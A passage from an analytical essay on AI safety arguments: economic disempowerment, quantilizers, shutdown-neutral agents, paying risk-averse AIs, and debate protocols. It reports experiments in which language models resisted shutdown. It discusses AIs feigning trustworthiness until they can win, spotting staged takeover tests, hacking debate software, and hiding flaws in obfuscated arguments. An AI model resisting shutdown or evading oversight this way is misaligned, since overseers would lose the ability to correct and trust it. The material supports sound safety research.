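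The argument therefore compares AI systems with workers rather than overseers, and on cost rather than ability. It also relies on an absolute threshold, because AI has to succeed often enough at nearly every kind of work that gives people influence.

### Comparative advantage

Economists have a well-known reason, comparative advantage, to expect that people will keep their jobs even if AI is better at all of them. Who should do a job depends on what each would otherwise be doing, as well as on who does it better. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith imagines an AI that could use a certain amount of computing either to give a medical appointment worth $1,000 or to do engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. If the AI sees the patient, it gives up $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense for the AI to do the engineering and the doctor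 to see the patient.

Smith says only that comparative advantage could keep people in well-paid work. For that to happen, something must limit AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of computing power. A shortage of energy doesn't meet this condition, because people need energy too. Horses had a comparative advantage at pulling things, but they lost their place in cities once people had more profitable uses for the land and effort that horses required. Smith therefore suggests limiting how much energy and land data centres can use. He also assumes that people will own the AI.

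*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* replies that the principle of comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that break down in a world of very capable AI. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) formally models such a world, in which computing can do every kind of work and grows without limit. If only people did some essential task, such as producing energy, that task would hold back the whole economy, so the economy eventually uses computing for it as well.

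People still have jobs in this model, and on average they earn more than they did before. But nobody pays a worker more than it would cost to replace her with computing. Smith expects that cost to keep rising as society gets richer, because AI will always have something more valuable to do. In Restrepo's model, the price of computing settles at a constant level, so wages stop growing while output continues to grow. Labour's share of GDP can't exceed

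H / (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's total computing and H is the computing it would take to replace everyone's work. As Q grows, the share falls towards zero.

This could take a long time. Restrepo puts today's computing at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing each of 5 billion workers took 10¹⁶ operations per second, computing would have to grow 50,000-fold before the formula limited labour's share to half. But *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) estimates that a language model needs only 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations per second for reasoning tasks. At 10¹³ per worker, 50-fold growth would be enough. The paper also finds that people could keep doing essential physical work for a long time if automating it takes enough computing, which would keep labour's share above zero.

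Workers gain more under other assumptions. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) assumes that people produce the AI, and in its model wages rise in step with GDP for workers whose employment doesn't interact with AI adoption. This result is reassuring only if such work continues to exist, which is disputed.

Comparative advantage is a weak reply to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument is about people's influence, though it is a good reply to the claim that people will have nothing to do. Everyone could have a well-paid job while wages made up 1% of GDP, and the government would still get almost all its revenue from sources other than wages.

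### Owners and voters

If AI systems do as they are told, the people giving the orders would seem to remain in charge. Shareholders would still own the companies and voters would still choose governments. Together they could pay everyone an income and ban whatever they disliked.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition could push society somewhere nobody chose even if every AI followed its instructions. Like the cautious company in the earlier example, an owner who insists on human decisions loses ground to owners who don't. They also cite Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison shows that owning capital doesn't guarantee lasting power, but since the entrepreneurs were human, it doesn't show that humanity as a whole can lose power this way.

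Elections might continue but matter less. Politicians could come to rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain what the law is, and a government with automated police would risk less by ignoring voters.

The objection succeeds against part of the argument. If AI is obedient, a few people may gain the power that most people lose, which is a different outcome from the disempowerment of humanity. To show that humanity as a whole would be disempowered, a defender has to explain why even the owners of the AI systems couldn't change course together. One possible reason is that agreements between rival companies and countries wouldn't last, which doesn't involve a capability gap. Another is that the owners would no longer understand their systems, in which case the argument again depends on a capability gap.

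### Conflict and collective resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that these scenarios treat people as passive. He says Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the risks worse but none that would limit them. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Writers have already gone on strike over AI, and the workers it threatens now are often skilled professionals who may be better at organising.

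Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union may cushion job losses better than the United States because it has stronger social protections. Fear of advanced AI might change how it develops before it arrives, which he calls a social singularity.

Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict and mostly assume that AI would help states predict and suppress unrest. They do consider forces that could slow the replacement of people, including mandatory human oversight and limits on what AI can own. They expect such rules mainly to delay it, because the more profit companies lose by following a rule, the more they gain by evading it.

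Jedlička's historical examples also support the opposing argument. He acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and replacement reduces that need. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective early, before people have seen the full effects of replacement. Jedlička accepts that a society might follow the gradual path for a long time before a revolt, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order.

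But he doesn't have to show that people would win early to refute the claim of permanent disempowerment. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need to show that every way back would close. If they argue that automated police would defeat any uprising, their argument again depends on a comparison of strength, this time between the rebels and the police.

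### What labour data can show

Researchers can use employment figures to test whether companies replace people where AI is cheaper. If hiring fell in the occupations most exposed to AI but not in similar, less exposed ones, that would be evidence of replacement, provided researchers could rule out other causes such as a slump in one industry.

These figures are much weaker evidence about influence. Employment can hold steady while labour's share of income falls. Kulveit and colleagues present an illustrative model in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages wouldn't be conclusive either. Change that has been slow so far could also become sudden. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which some firms use only people and others only machines, and finds that under certain conditions a smooth improvement in AI can suddenly eliminate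 the all-human firms.

Labour's share of GDP is a more direct measure, and in the United States it has stayed near 60% for over a century. A large and lasting fall would fit the argument, but monopolies or landlords taking a larger share could also cause one. Kulveit and colleagues would also track AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

Even these measures could miss an early stage of the process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real-world use of AI models, argues that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If such teams win business but their work reflects human values less well than purely human work, important decisions could drift away from what people want even while a person still holds every job.

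## Safety arguments based on what the AI wants

An AI that doesn't want to take over is safe even if it easily could, so a safety argument based on its motives might not have to compare its capabilities with its overseers'. But changing what AI systems want would do little to stop companies from replacing people with them, since that can happen without a hostile AI.

### Yudkowsky's omnipotence test

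In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, an encyclopedia entry last updated in 2016, Yudkowsky sets a demanding standard for such arguments. If an AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it, a good design would still cause no catastrophe, or would fail safely, for example by pausing to ask its users what to do. If the AI would do harm in that situation, Yudkowsky wants its developers to treat this as a bug, even if they are sure it will never have such power.

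His analogy is a rocket whose engines would explode if four planets lined up, because that would crash its code. NASA wouldn't ignore this just because the planets won't line up for a hundred years. A failure in one strange case suggests that the code mishandles a more general case, which might come up in another form.

If the AI is assumed to be omnipotent, its chance of success in the takeover inequality is 1, so it passes the test only if it values cooperating at least as much as a takeover that can't fail. The safety of an AI that passes doesn't depend on the capability gap, because a wider gap can't raise its chance of success above 1.

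The test rules out some common precautions as a main defence. Programmers who plan to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button assume they can react in time. Yudkowsky would instead have the AI detect its own new abilities and wait for approval before using them. He would also have it choose only from kinds of plans that people have approved, because a list of forbidden plans may miss some that a more capable AI can think of. If an AI searches for a way around a security measure, he considers the design faulty even if the search is bound to fail.

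Physical barriers can still serve as a second line of defence. Developers who have designed an AI not to want unapproved communication might also put its hardware in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Yudkowsky proposes that developers first assume every barrier will fail, and design an AI that stays harmless anyway. They then assume this design has failed, and add barriers that would hold an AI with realistic powers. These barriers amount to a control argument, so their success again depends on the AI's abilities.

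In a comment on the Arbital entry, one reader asks whether the test also covers a system with many parts, or a world with many AIs, in which one becomes all-knowing and the others don't. The reader thinks this kind of safety would be nice to have but ambitious, and doubts that it matters much, because the AI systems that design new ones would notice a massive difference in ability. When people can say fairly precisely what difference is safe, the reader isn't persuaded by the possible objection that if a design fails at a large enough difference, nobody should trust the real difference to be small enough.

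The person replying says that a good design would detect when one part gets too far ahead of another, and then limit the stronger part or shut down safely. They also ask what would keep the system safe if a large difference did arise. A third participant points out that the first reader had called such a difference unlikely but had not claimed it would be safe.

The dispute is about what Garrabrant calls robustness to relative scale. In an example from MIRI, one part of an AI becomes so capable that it tries to fool the part that forms the AI's beliefs. It might also fool a detector, so the reply depends on the assumption that the detector works, rather than the assumption that the parts stay equally capable. The assumption about the detector is easier to defend, at least if the detector stops the system while the difference in capability is still small.

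### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design that limits how hard an AI searches for the best action. MIRI's announcement of the proposal, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI whose task is to make money on the stock market. If it chooses the most profitable plan, it may crash the market, because its goal includes nothing about crashes.

A quantilizer starts from a trusted set of actions, such as the trades that experienced traders might make. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so if q is 0.01, it picks from the top 1%.

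Suppose an action picked at random from the whole trusted set causes a disaster with probability h. In the worst case, every disastrous action ranks in the best fraction q. Disastrous actions make up h/q of that fraction, so the quantilizer's chance of disaster is at most h/q. If h is 1 in a million and q is 0.01, the limit is 1 in 10,000. By the same reasoning, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a random action from the whole trusted set.

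This limit doesn't depend on how capable the AI or its overseers are. Even an AI that deliberately ranked the disasters first would cause a disaster at most once in 10,000 uses, as long as it couldn't change the trusted set or interfere with the random choice.

However, the limit applies to each use, so the total risk grows with repeated use. The table assumes that uses are independent, that h is 1 in a million, and that one trusted action in 10,000 is a brilliant solution, which the AI ranks first.

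| q | Chance of picking the brilliant solution | Highest risk per use | Highest risk over 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% |

Someone who can accept a 1% risk over 1,000 uses must set q to at least 0.1, and will then almost never get the brilliant solution. The trade-off is worse for harder tasks. If good solutions are as rare in the trusted set as disasters, a quantilizer that reliably finds a good solution has no useful limit on its risk. The design therefore suits tasks that people can already do fairly well, which excludes much of what developers want from very capable AI.

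Someone also has to know that h is as low as 1 in a million. To be 95% confident of this from experience alone, developers would need about three million samples from the trusted set without a disaster.

### Preferences that allow shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has worked on AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

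He proved a theorem in 2024 that shows why this is difficult. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains that the theorem concerns an AI that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. The AI will reliably try to prevent a press if it expects a better outcome from staying on, and to cause one if it expects a better outcome from being off. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the AI's preferences are consistent and that it doesn't mind tampering with the button as such.

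Thornley's remedy is an AI that has preferences only between outcomes of the same length. Such an AI prefers collecting 10 coins in one day to collecting 5 in one day, but it has no preference between any one-day outcome and any two-day outcome. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to gain extra time.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Suppose the AI were indifferent between 5 coins in one day and 20 coins in two days, and also between 10 coins in one day and 20 coins in two days. If its preferences were consistent, it would have to be indifferent between 5 and 10 coins in one day, so it would no longer care how well it did its job.

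Thornley and others designed a training reward that discourages an agent from repeatedly choosing the same length. Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment by Cullen and colleagues, who used this reward to train agents in gridworlds, which are small grids where an agent moves around collecting coins. Pressing a button in the grid makes the game longer. The researchers measured two things. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given how long its game turns out to be. Neutrality is how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

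Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

When there are two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each length half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

An agent can have high usefulness in this sense and still collect far fewer coins than an ordinary agent. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 2 in a long one. An ordinary agent always makes the game longer and collects 2 coins. A neutral agent does so half the time and averages 1.5, although both have a usefulness of 1. If the long game offers 100 coins, the neutral agent averages 50.5 while the ordinary agent collects 100. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will either go to jail or not, and that either way he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. This reasoning ignores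 that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores its influence on how long it runs.

Cullen and colleagues recognise this loss, but ignoring this influence also makes the agent safe. An agent that took the influence into account would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. The loss should be smaller where people, not the agent, decide how long it runs.

Thorstad also doubts that developers need such an unusual design. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running unless someone asks it to stop, because it respects people's wishes or because the request is evidence that something is wrong, as in the off-switch game. This reply works only if the AI cares what people want, and Thornley's design is meant for an AI that may not. Thorstad is right, though, that an imperfectly aligned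 AI might still care enough to stop when people warn it of a catastrophe.

Experiments suggest that language models resist shutdown less when their instructions are clear. Thorstad reviews a study in which Schlatter and colleagues told 13 models, partway through a series of maths problems, that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When that instruction took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore looks like confusion between two instructions. But the models had no reason to expect serious harm from continuing,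 so the study is weak evidence of what they would do in an emergency.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes lexicographic preferences, which rank obedience above everything else. The AI compares its options first by whether they respect the shutdown instruction, and considers its task only if they tie. If obedience instead added a fixed 1,000 points to an option's score, an AI capable enough to gain 10,000 by staying on would disobey. With lexicographic preferences, obedience doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. However, an AI that strictly followed them would give up any amount of useful work to make disobedience even slightly less likely.

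An AI that accepts shutdown won't try to overpower its overseer, but the overseer still has to decide when to shut it down. An overseer who can't tell that a long program the AI wrote contains a dangerous fault won't know to shut it down, so the safety argument still depends on the capability gap wherever the AI's work is hard to evaluate.

### Paying a risk-averse AI

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a defence in case an AI ends up wanting the wrong things. Developers would train the AI to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, and then pay it to cooperate. A risk-averse AI would, for example, take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100.

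An AI that simply maximises its expected resources is too expensive to pay. If it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it will want more than half the universe in exchange for not trying. Forethought would instead give the AI a utility function with an upper limit, where w is its wealth in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Having nothing is worth 0, $100 is worth about 0.63, and the whole universe is worth just under 1. Let p be the AI's chance of a successful rebellion and r the chance that people pay as promised. If a failed rebellion leaves it with nothing, the AI prefers a payment of x dollars when

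r × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > p

which means that x has to be more than 100 × ln(r / (r − p)). In Forethought's example, p is 50% and r is 51%, and a payment of $394 is enough. Spread over time, this comes to about 10 cents a day. Forethought recommends paying every copy, in case copies don't care about each other's income. For the 300 million copies in Karnofsky's scenario, that would be $30 million a day, far less than their work would be worth.

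The AI's chance of success still matters, as the table shows for an AI that is 90% sure of being paid.

| AI's chance of a successful rebellion | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $12 |
| 50% | $81 |
| 80% | $220 |
| 89% | $450 |
| 90% or more | No payment is enough |

Risk aversion limits how much the AI values success, but it can't make an uncertain payment better than a certain victory. The safety argument holds when the AI is at most as strong as everyone who would resist it, and fails when the gap is so large that rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay, so it must still account for relative capability. But it holds across a much larger gap than an argument that requires rebellion to be hopeless, and people can extend its range by reliably keeping their promises.

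Forethought accepts that the argument fails for extremely powerful AI. It hopes to pay somewhat weaker systems, which can't be sure whether an apparent opportunity to rebel is a test, to help make their successors safe. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that this would remove the warning signs, since an AI would rebel only once nobody could stop it. The reply was that people could also pay an AI to reveal that it or others are misaligned, which would give a similar warning without the damage.

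Too much risk aversion can make an AI less willing to cooperate. An extremely risk-averse AI would rather take a 99% chance of stealing $10 than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Paying a much less risk-averse AI to cooperate would still be affordable. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the payment in Forethought's example would rise to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day.

Researchers have begun to train models this way. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character. They gave a description to one copy of a model and trained another copy, which couldn't see it, to answer the same way. The training made all four models they used, which had between 9 and 31 billion parameters, more risk-averse, even in a multiple-choice format that the training hadn't included. When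 the researchers changed the format, for instance by hiding the choice inside a larger task, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly about 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on multiple-choice questions. On the two Gemma models, training on the questions worked at least as well.

As side effects, the larger Gemma model became too cautious about gambles it should have accepted, and all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. This preference could make some deals more expensive. Forethought suggests delaying payment for safety research until people can judge its quality. If the AI discounts future money by 10% a year, a five-year delay raises the payment from $394 to about $633. At 50% a year, it would be nearly $3,000.

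The models were also choosing between imaginary sums in a written scenario. Dhoot and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training on small stakes carried over only partly to much larger ones. The experiments are good evidence that training can change how a model answers questions about risk, but weak evidence about what the model would do if it had a real chance to seize power.

### Why the decisive test is unsafe

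Each of these safety arguments assumes that the AI has the motives its designers intended. That is already a difficulty for quantilizers, since one of the authors of the risk-aversion proposal calls training one an open problem. Even if training appears to work, someone has to verify the result. In an essay from a series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith explains why this is hard:

1. To rely on an AI's motives is to give it options that could cause a catastrophe and trust it to reject them.
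2. The only direct test of whether it will reject them is to give it such an option.
3. If it fails that test, people may not get another chance.
4. So developers have to predict how it will behave in dangerous situations from how it behaves in safe ones.

Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". It doesn't require the AI to be better than its evaluators at anything in particular, because even evaluators who match its ability can't safely test how it behaves when it could actually take over. But premise 1 assumes that a takeover would have a realistic chance of success. If the AI is too weak to succeed, every test is safe, so the argument still depends on the capability gap between the AI and everyone who would try to stop it.

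The prediction is harder still because evaluators may misjudge the AI's behaviour, or see that it is bad but be unable to train it away. They can't test some situations, such as the AI becoming much more intelligent. The AI may also be trying to mislead them, and they may not understand how it thinks. As the AI becomes more capable, fewer tests are safe unless the protections around it also improve. For example, a long conversation is a safe way to test a weak AI, but it becomes dangerous if the AI is persuasive enough to manipulate the tester.

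Carlsmith also gives reasons not to despair. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. Engineers landed people on the moon without being able to practise the full mission safely first. An AI needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every possible one. And even if flawed training taught an AI to cheat on its tasks, it wouldn't necessarily try to take over the world.

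His most practical reply is that researchers can study AI far more thoroughly than they can study people, who trust each other on much less evidence. Researchers can cheaply run the same AI through a huge number of situations, change one detail at a time, and see how each kind of training affects its behaviour.

More evidence of the same kind may not help. Suppose that, before testing, developers think an AI has an 80% chance of being trustworthy, a 10% chance of misbehaving openly, and a 10% chance of behaving well only until it can win. If it does well in safe tests, they can rule out open misbehaviour. The chance that it is waiting then rises to 11%, and another million safe tests would not change that, because the AI would pass them whether it was trustworthy or waiting.

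Evaluators can do better if they can fool the AI. Suppose they stage ten fake opportunities to take over, each with an independent 20% chance of fooling an AI that is waiting for a real one. If the AI rejects all ten, the chance that it is waiting falls to about 1.3%. If each fake has only a 2% chance of fooling it, the chance falls only to about 9.3%. As with the treacherous turn, the result depends on the capability gap. (An AI that recognises one fake will probably recognise similar ones, so the real improvement would be smaller.)

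A second dispute is about how far good behaviour in training extends to new situations. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár, which assumes that an AI is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. In a new situation, each goal that favours shutdown then has equally likely counterparts that favour other states where the AI can keep operating. With one such state, the AI has at most a 50% chance of favouring shutdown, and with nine, at most 10%.

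Thorstad replies that AI systems learn general ideas such as theft, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either, even if its training never mentioned albino snakes. This is a convincing objection to treating all the goals as equally likely, but it does less to rule out an AI that understands theft and avoids it only while people are watching.

With better tools for reading an AI's internal workings, overseers could distinguish an untrustworthy AI from a trustworthy one without giving either a dangerous option. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will speed up this research, although he warns that superhuman systems may think in ways that people can't understand. Success with one system would also be evidence that the method works, and that system could help make the next one safe. But each new system that can do more damage than the last has to be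 made safe on the first try.

Paying an AI to confess avoids some of these problems, because the overseers don't have to detect its deception. They only have to make honesty more attractive to the AI than deception. If a misaligned AI takes the money and spends it on what it really wants, the overseers learn something they might never have found themselves. If no AI comes forward, though, the developers can't tell whether their systems are trustworthy, don't believe the offer, or never became risk-averse.

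## Safety arguments based on proofs and debate

An overseer who can check an AI's work doesn't have to know the AI's goals. Some checking procedures are sound, which means they reject false claims with a stated probability, no matter how much more capable the AI is than the overseer.

### Freivalds' check

The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple example in 1977. Suppose an AI multiplies two matrices (grids of numbers), A and B, and claims that the product is C. The overseer picks a random list r of 0s and 1s, then computes A × (B × r) and C × r. To multiply a matrix by a list, she multiplies each number in a row by the matching number in the list, adds up the results, and repeats this for every row. If C is correct, the two answers always match.

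Let A have the rows (2, 3) and (1, 4), and let B have the rows (1, 0) and (2, 5). The true product has the rows (8, 15) and (9, 20), but the AI claims (8, 15) and (9, 21). Two of the four possible lists expose the error.

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (8, 9) | (8, 9) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (15, 20) | (15, 21) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (23, 29) | (23, 30) | Caught |

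Any wrong answer passes the test with probability at most 1/2. Let D be the true product minus C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Changing only the j-th number in r from 0 to 1 changes the i-th number in D × r by that entry, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero. Both choices are equally likely, which gives the bound of 1/2. The probability of passing 20 independent tests is therefore at most 1 in 1,048,576.

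The check also takes less computation than multiplying the matrices. With 1,000 rows and columns, the usual method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 tests take about 60 million steps.

A safety argument based on this check passes the test with three settings, because the proof doesn't depend on who produced C. The overseer only has to meet an absolute threshold. She must be able to do the arithmetic and pick numbers that the AI can't predict. If the AI knew that she would use (1, 0), it could put any error in the second column without being caught. An AI that can break into her random number generator can therefore defeat the check even if it is bad at matrix multiplication.

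### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover who has unlimited computing power but whom she doesn't trust. The procedure must have completeness, meaning that an honest prover can convince her of a true claim, and soundness, meaning that no prover is likely to convince her of a false one.

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a man claims that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he always knows. If they are the same, he can only guess, and the probability that he gets 20 answers right is about one in a million. So 20 right answers can convince her that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference herself.

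In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that an efficient verifier can use this method to check an unlimited prover's answer to any problem in PSPACE. A verifier is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve when its memory is limited in the same way, however long it takes. One example is whether a player can win with perfect play from a given position in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

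These proofs work only for exactly defined problems, but people often want AI to do work that only human judgement can assess, such as drafting a fair contract. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that Shamir's theorem fails for computations that consult human judgement as a black box. They solve this by making two provers compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols that handle such computations with only one prover, which would avoid the need to compare competitors.

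### AI safety via debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AIs to argue in front of a human judge. Both see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the winner, and one AI's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose Alice claims there are seven prime numbers up to 16, when there are six. The judge makes her split the total, and she says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows the second figure is false and challenges it. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the latter. After two more challenges, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge has checked a few additions and now only has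 to check whether 15 is prime. For the primes up to a billion, Bob would need only about 30 challenges.

Irving and colleagues prove that an efficient judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate, if both debaters play perfectly. Without debaters, she can decide only the problems she can solve herself. With a single AI that offers an answer and its evidence, she can also decide problems whose solutions are easy to check. Each further round of objections and replies extends what she can decide, up to PSPACE when the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question.

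As a safety argument, debate runs roughly as follows. The brackets mark where it uses ability.

1. The two AIs are about equally good at making arguments and finding flaws. (Gap between the debaters.)
2. Between such opponents, lying is harder than refuting a lie. (No gap as it stands.)
3. The judge can settle the simple point at which a debate ends. (Absolute threshold for the judge.)
4. Training brings both AIs close to the best possible play. (Absolute threshold for the debaters.)
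5. So the honest side wins, and training rewards honesty.

No premise compares the AIs' capabilities with the judge's. If she can check whether 15 is prime, it doesn't matter how much more capable the AIs are than she is. But premise 1 compares the AIs with each other, and Irving and colleagues accept that if Alice is too strong, she may tell lies that Bob can't refute.

The prime-counting debate shows how much this matters. Suppose Alice lies about only one of the two halves each time, and Bob picks the false half with the same probability at every challenge. If he ever picks the true half, Alice can tell the truth from then on and win.

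| Chance that Bob picks the false half | Chance that he wins with 4 challenges | Chance that he wins with 30 challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 74% |
| 90% | 66% | 4% |
| 50% | 6% | About 1 in a billion |

Comparing Alice with Bob instead of with a person is still an improvement, because developers can make Bob a copy of Alice but can't make a person as capable as a superhuman AI. Debate doesn't need what Garrabrant calls robustness to relative scale if its two strongest parts are always the same model.

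Copies can cause their own problems. Irving and colleagues describe a misaligned Alice who hacks the debate software so that both sides win, which leaves Bob no reason to report her. They also worry that some judges may fall below the threshold in premise 3, because people tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. A debate about advanced mathematics might end with a logical step full of terms the judge has never seen, and nobody knows how reliably people can check such steps.

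### Obfuscated arguments

Evenly matched debaters aren't enough for premise 2 either. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports tests of debate with people in every role. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Standard tests quickly show that it has smaller factors, but nobody has found them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but an opponent who could tell which, and keep doing so as the ranges got smaller, could factor the number. The dishonest debater therefore wins even with no capability gap between the debaters, because hiding a flaw is easier than finding it.

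Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, since the judge might see that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. Their debates about physics questions worried them more, because the dishonest arguments looked like honest ones. An honest argument can also be long, and a single mistake can invalidate it. The judge hears one debater say a flaw is very unlikely and the other say it is more likely, and almost every step she checks is correct.

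An overseer can trust an argument that is too long to check in full if random checks would probably expose any error that makes its conclusion wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and she checks 20 of them at random. If a single bad step is enough to ruin the argument, she has a 98% chance of missing it. If it takes at least 300 bad steps, the chance that she misses all of them is less than 1 in 1,000. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions depend on arguments that are too long to check in full and too fragile to check by sampling.

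An expert can also be right for reasons she can't spell out. A physicist may be justifiably 90% confident in a claim because of long experience, yet unable to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An AI could be in the same position for much of what it knows.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, the protocol in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids the problem by making Alice write out her full argument. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. To lie about RSA-2048 under this protocol, Alice would have to write out checks of more numbers than any computer could list, so she can't make the argument.

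The honest debater doesn't need much more computing power than the original task takes, while the dishonest one may have unlimited computing power. The proof therefore holds for any capability gap between the debaters, provided that the honest one can do the task. If the judge's answers never vary, the number of human judgements doesn't depend on the argument's length.

The protocol makes demanding assumptions. The AI must be able to write down the whole argument, and a person must be able to check all of it given enough time. The AIs must also predict human judgement very accurately.

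Human judgement is often noisy, so the paper has the AI state probabilities. In one example, an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw. The AI estimates that a rater would agree about the flaw with probability 3/4. If its opponent objects, the judge asks human raters and accepts the decision if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

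For this version, the conclusion must not be too sensitive to small changes in people's opinions. If K is the largest factor by which such changes can grow, the number of judgements depends on K but not on the length of the argument. However, a fixed number can be very large. With the constants in the paper's protocol and K = 1, checking one disputed human judgement takes

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million

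separate answers from raters. A machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical design could probably manage with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't promise that. It also guarantees only that the honest side wins with probability 3/5. If the developers ran 101 independent debates and took the majority result, the honest side would win about 98% of the time.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

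*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol meant to keep debates short without rewarding obfuscation. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge.

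Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. In ordinary debate, Bob has to choose one and is wrong nine times out of ten. Here he can say that the main claim is false and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and says that his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average reward is

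0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice benefits only if she knows something about the subclaims that Bob's estimates don't reflect. The paper proves that Bob can always find estimates that leave her with almost no such advantage, but he may need more computing power than she does. The bound on the computation he needs includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The argument therefore still depends on the debaters' relative computing power, and it assumes that Bob has more. Developers can give him more by letting him consult many copies of Alice, but only if she never splits a claim into more than a few subclaims.

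An honest Alice must also know the answer to every subclaim, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, and a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

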